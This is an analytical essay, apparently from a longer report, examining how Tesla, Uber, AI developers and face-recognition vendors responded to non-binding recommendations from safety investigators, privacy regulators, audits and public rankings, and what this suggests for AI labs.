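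On 25 October 2021, Homendy sent a public letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla was by then letting customers try "Full Self-Driving", software that automates more of the driving but still needs a watchful driver, on public roads. Homendy wrote that Tesla was doing this without first addressing "the very design shortcomings" behind earlier fatal crashes, and pointed out that the company had not responded to the board's recommendations in four years. In *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, Krisher (2021) noted that Tesla had disbanded its media relations department and hadn't responded to a request for comment.

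The letter also attributed further crashes to Tesla's inaction. This is hard to prove for any single crash, because a distracted driver might have ignored a better warning too. The Delray Beach crash is the most persuasive example because the board had already recommended safeguards after a very similar accident.

### What Tesla did when NHTSA stepped in

Two months before Homendy's letter, NHTSA had opened the investigation it had considered unnecessary a year earlier. It covered 765,000 Teslas and came after 12 crashes in which cars using Tesla's driver-assistance software had hit parked emergency vehicles, injuring at least 17 people and killing one. NHTSA sent Tesla 11 pages of questions that the company had to answer by a deadline.

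Tesla left the NTSB without an official reply for four years but started answering NHTSA within about two months. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla sent NHTSA part of its answer by the deadline and asked the agency to keep all of it confidential. Tesla had also updated Autopilot to detect emergency vehicles better. NHTSA then complained that the company had made a safety repair without formally declaring a recall (Morris, 2021, *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*).

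Tesla made a much larger change in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. A software update added warnings and checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. The update dealt with a problem the board had first raised six years earlier in its advice on monitoring drivers.

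This sequence fits the decision rule well. The board could embarrass Tesla, but many people bought its cars anyway. NHTSA could fine the company for withholding answers and order a recall, so ignoring NHTSA would have been much more expensive than ignoring the board. The software update also cost Tesla far less than replacing parts in two million cars would have, which makes the case a useful comparison for AI labs. Tesla could have sent a similar update years earlier, so technical difficulty doesn't explain most of the delay.

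The NTSB's advice may have made NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot more likely. The board had asked for one before NHTSA opened it, and its reports on earlier crashes had already described how drivers stopped paying attention. But NHTSA based its decision on the crashes with emergency vehicles, and a new administration had taken office since the agency's earlier refusal, so NHTSA might have opened the investigation anyway.

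NHTSA's powers didn't fully solve the problem either. In April 2024 it concluded that Tesla's features had not done enough to keep drivers engaged, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, and it began to examine whether the recall had worked. Later, after nine crashes, it stepped up a separate investigation into whether Full Self-Driving misses hazards in poor visibility. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that an update from Tesla might have prevented only some of those crashes. In September 2026 a member of Congress was still urging NHTSA to act on drivers who misuse the software, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

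Investigators' criticism of a company is more believable when they also publish findings that clear it. In 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

### Where the recommendations stood in 2026

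In March 2026 the recommendation on monitoring drivers was still open for all six carmakers. The board rated five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable. Its report didn't name the company with the unacceptable response, but it was probably Tesla, the only one that hadn't replied by 2021. The board's request that NHTSA investigate Autopilot was also still open, and the board rated NHTSA's response acceptable.

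For the five companies that replied, an open recommendation with an acceptable rating means that the board liked their plans, but it doesn't show whether they finished the work. Some may have finished without telling the board. Counting replies would make the 2017 recommendations look like a success, since five of the six companies replied, but none of the recommendations had been closed.

Ford, which wasn't selling cars with partial automation in 2017, didn't receive the recommendations the board issued that year. When Ford later introduced its BlueCruise system, it included a camera that follows the driver's eyes, the kind of improvement the board had wanted from the other six companies. Ford may have learned from the board's published advice, but European safety ratings also reward eye tracking, and suppliers were already selling the technology. So we can't assume that the five companies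 improved their systems because of the letters they received.

The camera also didn't always make drivers pay attention. In February 2024 a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road for only one second in total, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system had warned the driver twice in the previous half-minute, but it counted each glance as attention and reset the timer for the next warning, so the driver received no further alert.

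Carrying out a recommendation does not necessarily reduce risk. A carmaker could truthfully report that it had replaced a crude steering-wheel sensor with a camera, and the board could reasonably approve, while a driver still spent most of the time looking at a screen. The board discovered this weakness only by investigating another fatal crash and reconstructing what the driver saw.

The board has asked Ford to warn drivers about repeated short distractions and to detect when they are looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running. Ford responded publicly that the board had found no defect in how the current system works and that many other carmakers sell comparable products, according to CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*.

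### Uber after the Tempe crash

Uber responded much more cooperatively after one of its experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Uber had switched these off while its software was driving, without fully replacing their functions. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to keep these systems running alongside its own, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

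Uber made that repair before the board issued its recommendations in November 2019, so the advice can't have been the only reason for it. The board then asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The board closed that recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The closure alone doesn't show that the system was finished.

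The board also asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety reports before testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to check whether those reports described adequate safeguards. In 2021 it still rated NHTSA's response to both requests as unacceptable. The board had also asked a national association of state vehicle officials to encourage states to review companies' safety plans before issuing test permits, and it rated the association's response as acceptable.

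Two companies are too few to show why Uber cooperated and Tesla didn't, but their situations were very different. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash, and the company needed public officials' trust to return to the roads. It had no self-driving product on sale, and it gave up little by leaving Volvo's automatic braking on. Tesla was already selling Autopilot to the public and needed nobody's permission to continue. Limiting where customers could use it would have taken away part of what they had paid for.

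An AI lab could be in either position, depending on when a tester reports a fault. Before launch, the lab can add a safeguard without taking anything away from customers, and it may want officials' support. Once businesses have built the model into their products, a restriction could break those products, so the lab has more reason to do what Tesla did.

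## Have AI companies followed privacy regulators' recommendations?

Privacy regulators in Britain, South Korea and Canada have recommended that AI companies make changes, without ordering them to comply. The companies accepted most of this advice, at least formally. They resisted mainly when a regulator wanted them to switch off a popular product or give up data their business depended on.

These cases resemble the government AI institutes more closely than the aircraft and restaurant cases do, because the advice went to AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. But privacy regulators, unlike the institutes, oversee laws that already bind these companies, so a company that receives their advice has reason to think it may be breaking the law. A company that acts on that advice might still ignore the results of an institute's safety test.

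### British audits of hiring software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, audited developers and providers of AI tools that employers use to find, screen and score job candidates. The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. Among other problems, the auditors found a lack of accuracy testing and unnecessary collection of personal data.

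In November, the ICO (2024) announced that the companies had accepted or partially accepted every recommendation. "Partially accepted" could cover a wide range of responses, though. For example, if the ICO told a company to explain its scores to candidates and to stop guessing their ethnicity from their names, the company could partially accept the advice by adding the explanation but continuing to guess. The announcement also describes what the companies agreed to do, and some may not have finished the work.

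The companies had volunteered for the audits, which probably matters even more. Suppose a regulator invites ten companies to be audited. Six agree and accept all the advice, while four decline because they expect criticism and don't intend to change. The regulator can truthfully report a 100 percent acceptance rate, although only 60 percent of the companies it invited were willing to act. Government AI institutes have the same problem with unreleased models.

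The audits also left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data (Inside Privacy, *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*), so they are weak evidence about companies that build chatbots.

The audited companies had good reasons to cooperate. The ICO can order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also published a list of questions for employers to ask before they buy a hiring tool, so an uncooperative company could lose sales.

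### South Korea's advice to six AI developers

From November 2023 to March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) inspected businesses that develop large language models or sell services based on them, according to Chambers' *Trends and Developments*. It then recommended that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies, Naver and Wrtn, improve their privacy measures, as MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) reported. One concern was whether a company's employees could read people's conversations with its chatbot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies*.

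That June the PIPC finished inspecting four services that apply AI to particular tasks, including DeepL's translation service. Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* reported that the PIPC had recommended changes to several businesses' practices, including those of SK Telecom, whose assistant summarises phone calls.

The PIPC regularly checks what companies have done about its decisions. In December 2025 it announced that companies had dealt with 103 of 108 measures, or about 95 percent (Asia Business Daily, *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements*, 2025). The rate was almost the same at the next check in May 2026, when companies had dealt with 211 of 222 (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Commission confirmed KakaoTalk, Naver, Coupang, Baemin, and Karrot implemented*).

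Both figures count a submitted plan as a success. If companies had finished 60 of the 108 measures and sent plans for another 43, the PIPC would still report 95 percent, but the completion rate would be 56 percent. MLex's *South Korea flags 95% follow-through on privacy corrective orders* (2025) shows that the December figure also combines recommendations with binding orders and covers other industries, such as insurance. We therefore can't use it to determine how the six AI developers responded to non-binding recommendations.

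The PIPC later compared privacy policies across seven sectors and found those of generative AI services relatively weak, Digital Today reported. Some were vague about how long the company would keep personal data, and some said it shared data with unnamed "partners". In March 2026 the PIPC met eleven companies to discuss clearer policies, including all six that had received the 2024 advice, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*.

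Two years after the PIPC began advising the industry, it was still finding fairly basic faults. But the review doesn't prove that any of the six had ignored the earlier recommendations, which covered more than privacy policies.

### DeepSeek's two-month suspension

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025, and the PIPC soon began inspecting it. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service. Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek agreed to stop new downloads in the country from 15 February.

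In April the PIPC found that the app had sent what users typed and information about their devices to a cloud platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that it had used the platform partly to improve security, according to Asia Business Daily. The app also gave users no way to keep their prompts out of AI training, and it didn't check their ages, although DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek fixed both faults during the inspection.

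The PIPC also recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had transferred. Five days after the decision, DeepSeek issued a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described DeepSeek as only partially accepting the recommendations.

The suspension gave DeepSeek a reason to move quickly, because it could gain no new Korean users until downloads resumed. A PIPC official had said that DeepSeek could decide when to resume them if it accepted and carried out the recommendations. Non-binding processes don't usually put this kind of pressure on a company while it considers its answer.

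It is also debatable how voluntary the process was. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) described the result as an order. Under Korean law, a company that accepts a corrective recommendation after this type of inspection is treated as having been ordered to comply, so accepting it creates a legal duty.

The PIPC can also severely penalize companies that break privacy law. It has made a company destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The PIPC has since fined the online retailer Coupang a record 624.681 billion won over data breaches.

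In November 2025 the PIPC presented DeepSeek's voluntary suspension and repairs in a competition for good public administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. This suggests the PIPC was pleased with the outcome, but it was not a neutral judge because it was competing for an award for its own work.

### Two refusals in Canada

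Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has to rely much more on persuasion. Under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which covers private companies, the commissioner can investigate, publish findings and recommend changes. If a company refuses, the commissioner has to ask the Federal Court for an order.

In 2019, Canada's federal and British Columbia privacy commissioners found that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent or properly protected its users' information. Facebook disputed the findings and refused to follow the commissioners' recommendations. The case concerned a quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife", which appeared on Facebook in 2013. Only 272 Canadians installed it, but Facebook estimates that the app may have exposed the data of more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that took part in the case.

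Canada's federal privacy commissioner took Facebook to court in early 2020, lost in 2023 and won on appeal in September 2024, according to a timeline in iask.ca's *Supreme Court of Canada will hear 2023 Meta privacy ruling appeal* (2025). The victory had little immediate effect because the appeal court put its order on hold that December. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision, according to the docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. It had apparently still not ruled in late October, when Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) discussed the commissioner's arguments in the case.

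For about seven years, Facebook was under no enforceable order to follow the commissioner's recommendations. The delay doesn't show that Facebook was wrong to refuse. One court agreed that the commissioner hadn't proved the case, and the appeal raises real legal questions. According to Mondaq's *Privacy goes to the top court*, the judges must decide what counts as meaningful consent and how closely a company must watch the outside businesses that receive its users' data.

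Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs copied from the internet. In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta recommended that it stop collecting images of people in Canada and delete those it already had. Clearview had left the Canadian market during the investigation, but it rejected the findings and refused to follow the recommendations. The three provincial regulators, unlike the federal commissioner, could issue orders, and they did so that December. Clearview challenged the orders in court.

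### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

The same four regulators got more cooperation from OpenAI. In May 2026 they concluded that the company had broken Canadian privacy laws by collecting too much personal information without valid consent to train early versions of ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists what OpenAI had already done in response and what it promised to do.

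OpenAI had added a filter that finds and masks details such as names and phone numbers in its training data. It had also set rules for how long it keeps personal information and retired the older models. It had three months to start warning people using ChatGPT without an account, before they typed anything, that it might train on their chats. It had six months to make the data that users can request about themselves easier to understand. It also agreed to send the regulators a report every quarter until it had met all its commitments.

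OpenAI did all this while disagreeing with the findings. It said it complied with privacy law "in most respects", according to AI Law Wiki's *Canada OpenAI Privacy Investigation 2026* (2026).

The regulators probably didn't cause every change. Labs routinely replace old models, and the backgrounder counts ChatGPT's web search as an improvement in accuracy, though customers would have wanted it anyway. The promise to warn users within three months is better evidence of the regulators' influence, because OpenAI had little commercial reason to discourage people from sharing information.

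The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that the measures OpenAI had completed or promised would address the concerns under federal law, so he called the complaint "conditionally resolved" (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, 2026). British Columbia and Alberta disagreed because OpenAI's models still depend on data scraped from the internet and those provinces' laws have different rules on consent. Quebec also considered the consent problem unresolved.

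OpenAI had agreed to change how it handles scraped data but had not given up the data. It could build a filter fairly easily, but asking permission from everyone whose personal information appears on the public web would be close to impossible, and a chatbot trained without that material would probably be much worse.

### Grok's image generator

In late December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that made it easier to edit other people's pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Users soon produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about three million such images in eleven days. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), cites this estimate but takes no position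 on the exact number.

The companies made their first technical fixes before the commissioner opened the investigation on 15 January. xAI stopped Grok's account on X from responding to these requests on 8 January and extended the block to its other versions of Grok on 14 January. Public anger is a more likely cause of those fixes than the Canadian findings, which came out five months later.

X Corp. told the commissioner's office in March that its measures had cut violations by about half. The office replied that it didn't know the original number. News reports had put Grok's worldwide output at more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. If that was the starting rate, halving it would still leave about 72,000 images a day. xAI supplied no figures to show whether its measures had worked in the separate Grok app.

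X Corp. and xAI responded to each of the office's five recommendations, whereas Tesla gave the NTSB no official reply for four years.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Suspend the image tool, Grok Imagine, until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient | Refused as unwarranted |
| Within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products | Accepted, though the companies said they already had such processes |
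| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Within six months, document regular checks for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Accepted, and xAI said it had begun making more checks |
| Within three months, report progress on user warnings and on assessments before release | Accepted |

The companies accepted four of the five recommendations but refused the only one that would have stopped the images immediately. The four they accepted would help the regulator monitor the problem or make a similar one less likely later.

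The companies strengthened their safeguards during the investigation. For example, they got better at detecting requests to remove clothing and limited image generation in one part of the Grok app to subscribers. The subscriber restriction may also have made them money. But they hadn't shown that the new safeguards worked, so the office declined to call the complaint resolved. The companies promised quarterly reports with statistics, which should make future claims, such as a 50 percent reduction, easier to check.

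IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that Dufresne said the office lacked the powers to enforce its findings effectively. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes a complaint that the safeguards should have been in place from the start, "Not after the harms."

### Why companies accepted some requests and refused others

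Companies might refuse advice because it is expensive, because it threatens their core business, or because an order is unlikely to follow. This table applies those three explanations to the main requests, using rough judgements of cost.

| Request | Likely cost | Did it affect the core business? | Who could issue an order? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve hiring tools in Britain | Mostly low | Rarely | The regulator | Accepted, at least in part |
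| DeepSeek: suspend the service in South Korea | Moderate | Yes, in one country | The regulator | Stopped new downloads |
| Facebook: get meaningful consent before apps receive data | High | Partly | A court | Refused |
| Clearview: delete images of people in Canada | High | Yes | Provincial regulators or a court | Refused |
| OpenAI: filter data and inform users | Moderate | Only slightly | Provincial regulators or a court | Accepted |
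| OpenAI: meet provincial consent rules for scraped data | Very high | Yes | Provincial regulators | Unresolved |
| xAI and X Corp.: provide audits and reports | Low to moderate | No | A court | Accepted |
| xAI and X Corp.: suspend Grok Imagine | High | Yes | A court | Refused |

A request's effect on the company's core business fits these results best, although it is hard to separate from cost, because withdrawing a main product or the data behind it is usually also the most expensive change. xAI's agreement to annual audits is weak evidence that the effect on the core business matters apart from cost. The audits required money and staff time and could produce embarrassing results, but they let xAI keep selling the product.

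DeepSeek is the main exception, because it stopped new downloads of its only well-known app, but only in one country, and people who already had the app didn't have to delete it. The Canadian recommendation covered Grok Imagine on all of xAI's and X Corp.'s products. DeepSeek also faced a regulator that could issue an order itself, whereas the Canadian commissioner would have had to go to court for one.

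The prospect of an order probably matters, and so does how soon it could arrive. In the decision rule's invented figures, binding action would cost a company $200 million. If that cost is seven years away and the company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, avoiding it is worth about $103 million today. The company also earns money from the disputed practice until then.

But companies don't always agree to change, even when a regulator can order them to. The provincial regulators had that power over OpenAI, and it still hadn't satisfied them on consent. Clearview fought orders the same regulators had issued. When complying would remove the data a company's product is made from, even a fairly likely order may not persuade it to comply.

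Differences in acceptance rates between countries also don't show the effect of regulators' powers, because the companies were in different situations. The ICO audited volunteers, while the Canadian commissioner investigated Facebook and xAI after public scandals. Facebook and xAI had more to lose by agreeing. For example, if Facebook had accepted that it broke the law, it might have helped people who were suing it.

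A fairer comparison is between two cases involving the same company, regulator and federal law. Meta, formerly Facebook, was still fighting the 2019 findings when it agreed to different changes in a letter that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published on 3 December. The second case was about users who couldn't get back into hacked or disabled accounts. The office had raised the problem with Meta in February 2025. Meta made some improvements, but complaints kept increasing, and the commissioner opened a formal investigation in April 2026.

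Meta then promised several improvements within six months, such as making the appeal process easier for users to find. The commissioner paused the investigation. If Meta breaks its promises, the commissioner can resume it after giving the company 30 days to comply.

The commissioner had no more power to give orders than in 2019, and had asked the Federal Court only that August to make Google remove certain search results after it refused a recommendation, as Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026) reported. The biggest difference was probably that Meta can repair an appeals page without changing how it makes money. The letter also says that Meta admits no wrongdoing, and the commissioner will drop the investigation without a finding against Meta if it keeps its promises.

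## Did AI companies improve after public tests and rankings?

AI companies have often fixed specific faults after outsiders measured and published them. In the best-documented case, face-analysis software from three companies made far fewer errors within months of a critical study. Later scorecards graded AI companies' documents and policies, some of which also improved. But over the same period, four leading labs weakened their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

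### Gender Shades

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wanted to know whether it worked equally well for everyone. Existing test photos were poorly suited to checking this, since in one well-known collection 86 percent of the faces had lighter skin. So the researchers assembled a new set from photos of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people.

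*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used these photos to test software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The software misjudged the gender of up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

The companies received a version of the paper that did not name them on 19 December 2017, before The New York Times reported the named results on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, two weeks after the newspaper story. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. IBM could hardly have rebuilt its software in two weeks, so it probably started before publication, when it knew the results would soon come out.

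*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the three companies' new versions in August 2018. It also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered. This table shows how often each company's software misjudged darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate, May 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
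| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group for which their error rates had been highest, although IBM still misclassified about one in six. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

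### Did naming cause the improvement?

General progress in machine learning does not seem to explain the improvement. All five companies sold similar software and could use the same advances, yet in 2018 Amazon and Kairos had error rates much like those of the named companies a year earlier.

This comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Kairos had started at 42 percent, for example, it would have improved by more than IBM without any public criticism. Raji and Buolamwini also picked the two companies deliberately, Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft, so it may have had fewer people to work on the problem.

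Two other pieces of evidence make it more likely that naming the companies had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which would meet the strict attribution test that Casper and colleagues used for AI labs. Amazon also seems to have improved its system after researchers named it in the second study, in January 2019.

That October, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photos of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy at judging gender between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had released a new version after the audit. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. Celebrity photos may be easier to judge than the parliamentary ones, so we can't read Amazon's result as a fall from 31 percent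 to almost nothing, though Clarifai still did badly on the same photos.

Microsoft's and Amazon's software did much worse at estimating age, with both showing gaps of about 29 points between the best- and worst-served groups. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. I find this plausible, but the age result is weaker evidence than the gender result. Each group contained only 20 celebrities, some of whom may look unusually young for their age, and Clarifai's gap on age was smaller, at 11 points.

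IBM's account of its own progress shows why outsiders need to repeat a test. The company recreated the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. But IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. A customer who needed an answer for every photo would have seen many more errors.

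The repair was also fairly attractive to the companies. They appear to have relied mainly on more varied training photos, and their software became more accurate overall, which they could advertise. Under the decision rule, acting had little downside for them and may even have been a net benefit. But it could also burden people outside the companies. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

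### NIST's face recognition tests

The US government has tested face recognition for years through NIST, the standards agency that also houses the American AI institute. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on secret photos so that nobody can train on the test. It publishes the results under each developer's name. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist who works on the tests, stresses in the slide deck *Face Recognition* that the tests are neither a certification nor a purchasing decision. Developers therefore have no pass mark to meet, as with the UK institute's tests, but they do get a public ranking.

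In December 2019, NIST published the results of testing 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos. When deciding whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of two different white people. Some algorithms from Asian countries had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that developers could reduce the problem by changing the photos they train on.

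NIST now keeps a public table, *FRTE Demographics*, which lists how many times higher each algorithm's error rate is for its worst-served group than for its best-served one. Suppliers care about these results. In 2022 the French company Idemia claimed to have the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Four years later, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was still citing its NIST results in press releases. This looks like pressure from buyers, who can use the ranking when they choose a supplier.

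The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that face recognition error rates have roughly halved every two years in some tests. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between demographic groups have also been shrinking among the newest algorithms that estimate age. Microsoft and Amazon did badly on that task in 2019.

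It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from NIST's publicity. Most of the industry takes part, so there is no group of untested companies to compare with, and better neural networks would have improved the software anyway. Large gaps between demographic groups also remain. One algorithm in Grother's slides wrongly matches two young men from eastern Europe about once in 24,000 comparisons and two young men from west Africa about once in 1,550, or roughly 15 times as often.

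A better algorithm also can't prevent every harm. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of someone in a hood, though the police had no other evidence that supported the match. NIST tests algorithms, so its rankings give police departments no reason to stop using bad photos or to look for a second piece of evidence.

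### Stanford's transparency scores

Face recognition tests have right and wrong answers, but researchers who want to compare whole companies usually have to score what the companies disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from a team led by Stanford University, gave ten developers of general-purpose models a score out of 100. Developers earned a point for each item they disclosed about how they built a model, what it could do and how people used it. The team said it hoped the scores would encourage companies to disclose more.

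The average score rose sharply in the second edition and then fell back in the third. The team changed its method each time.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Who gathered the evidence | Scoring criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Seven companies, with the researchers covering the other six | New set |

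The average score rose 21 points in seven months, partly because companies disclosed more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items while preparing their reports. The gains were spread fairly evenly across items on how companies built their models, the models themselves and how they were used. But a company that writes its own report can point to documents that a researcher might miss, so some of the higher scores may reflect better evidence about existing practices. The two averages also covered different groups of companies.

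The fall in 2025 doesn't show that companies became more secretive, because the criteria also changed. Suppose the old criteria required a company to describe its training data and the new ones required it to name the main sources. A company that left the same vague paragraph on its website would lose a point without having withdrawn anything. To measure the change in openness, the team would have to score the same companies on the same criteria in both years.

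In 2025, the index team asked 23 companies to submit reports, and only seven did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM a 95, the highest score in the index's history, while the other 12 companies averaged about 36. A high score was therefore possible, but most companies scored far lower.

A transparency score is also a poor measure of danger, because a lab could earn every available point for fully describing a reckless training method.

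### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades safety practices more directly. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta received an F. This table shows the two most recent sets of grades. Scores use the American grade point scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

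| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, helped by a more detailed safety framework and more testing. It also began paying outsiders to find faults that could lead to catastrophic harm. But its grade rose only from D to D+, and it moved up partly because companies with similar grades fell.

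xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. The reviewers criticised its thin testing for dangerous abilities and the sexualised images that Grok had produced. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time.

The index may have contributed to Meta's improvement, but new laws are at least as likely a cause. The institute itself notes that Meta and other companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

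Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he also said that more than half the companies now answer the survey, after showing little interest at first. Five of the nine did so in 2026. This shows that companies pay some attention to the index, but answering a survey takes little effort, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index's success.

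### How much the grades can tell us

The institute's critics have good reason to be cautious about its grades. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer grades every area. The institute publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

Small changes in the panel can change a grade. If three reviewers give a lab 2, 2 and 3 points, it averages 2.33 and gets a C+. If a fourth reviewer gives it 1.7, the average drops to 2.18 and the grade to a C, even though the lab has done nothing new. The panel gained a member before the summer edition, which also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and one sentence of the report still describes its grade as a C+. I wouldn't treat OpenAI's lower grade as evidence that it became less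 safe.

The institute is also a campaign group. Axios noted that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Two of its indicators give companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reasonably oppose that ban and still test its models carefully.

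Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It told Axios that its business customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine open models. This is partly fair, because Mistral can't run a filter on a customer's own computers. But the reviewers also marked it down for having no published safety framework, and it could publish one while keeping its models open.

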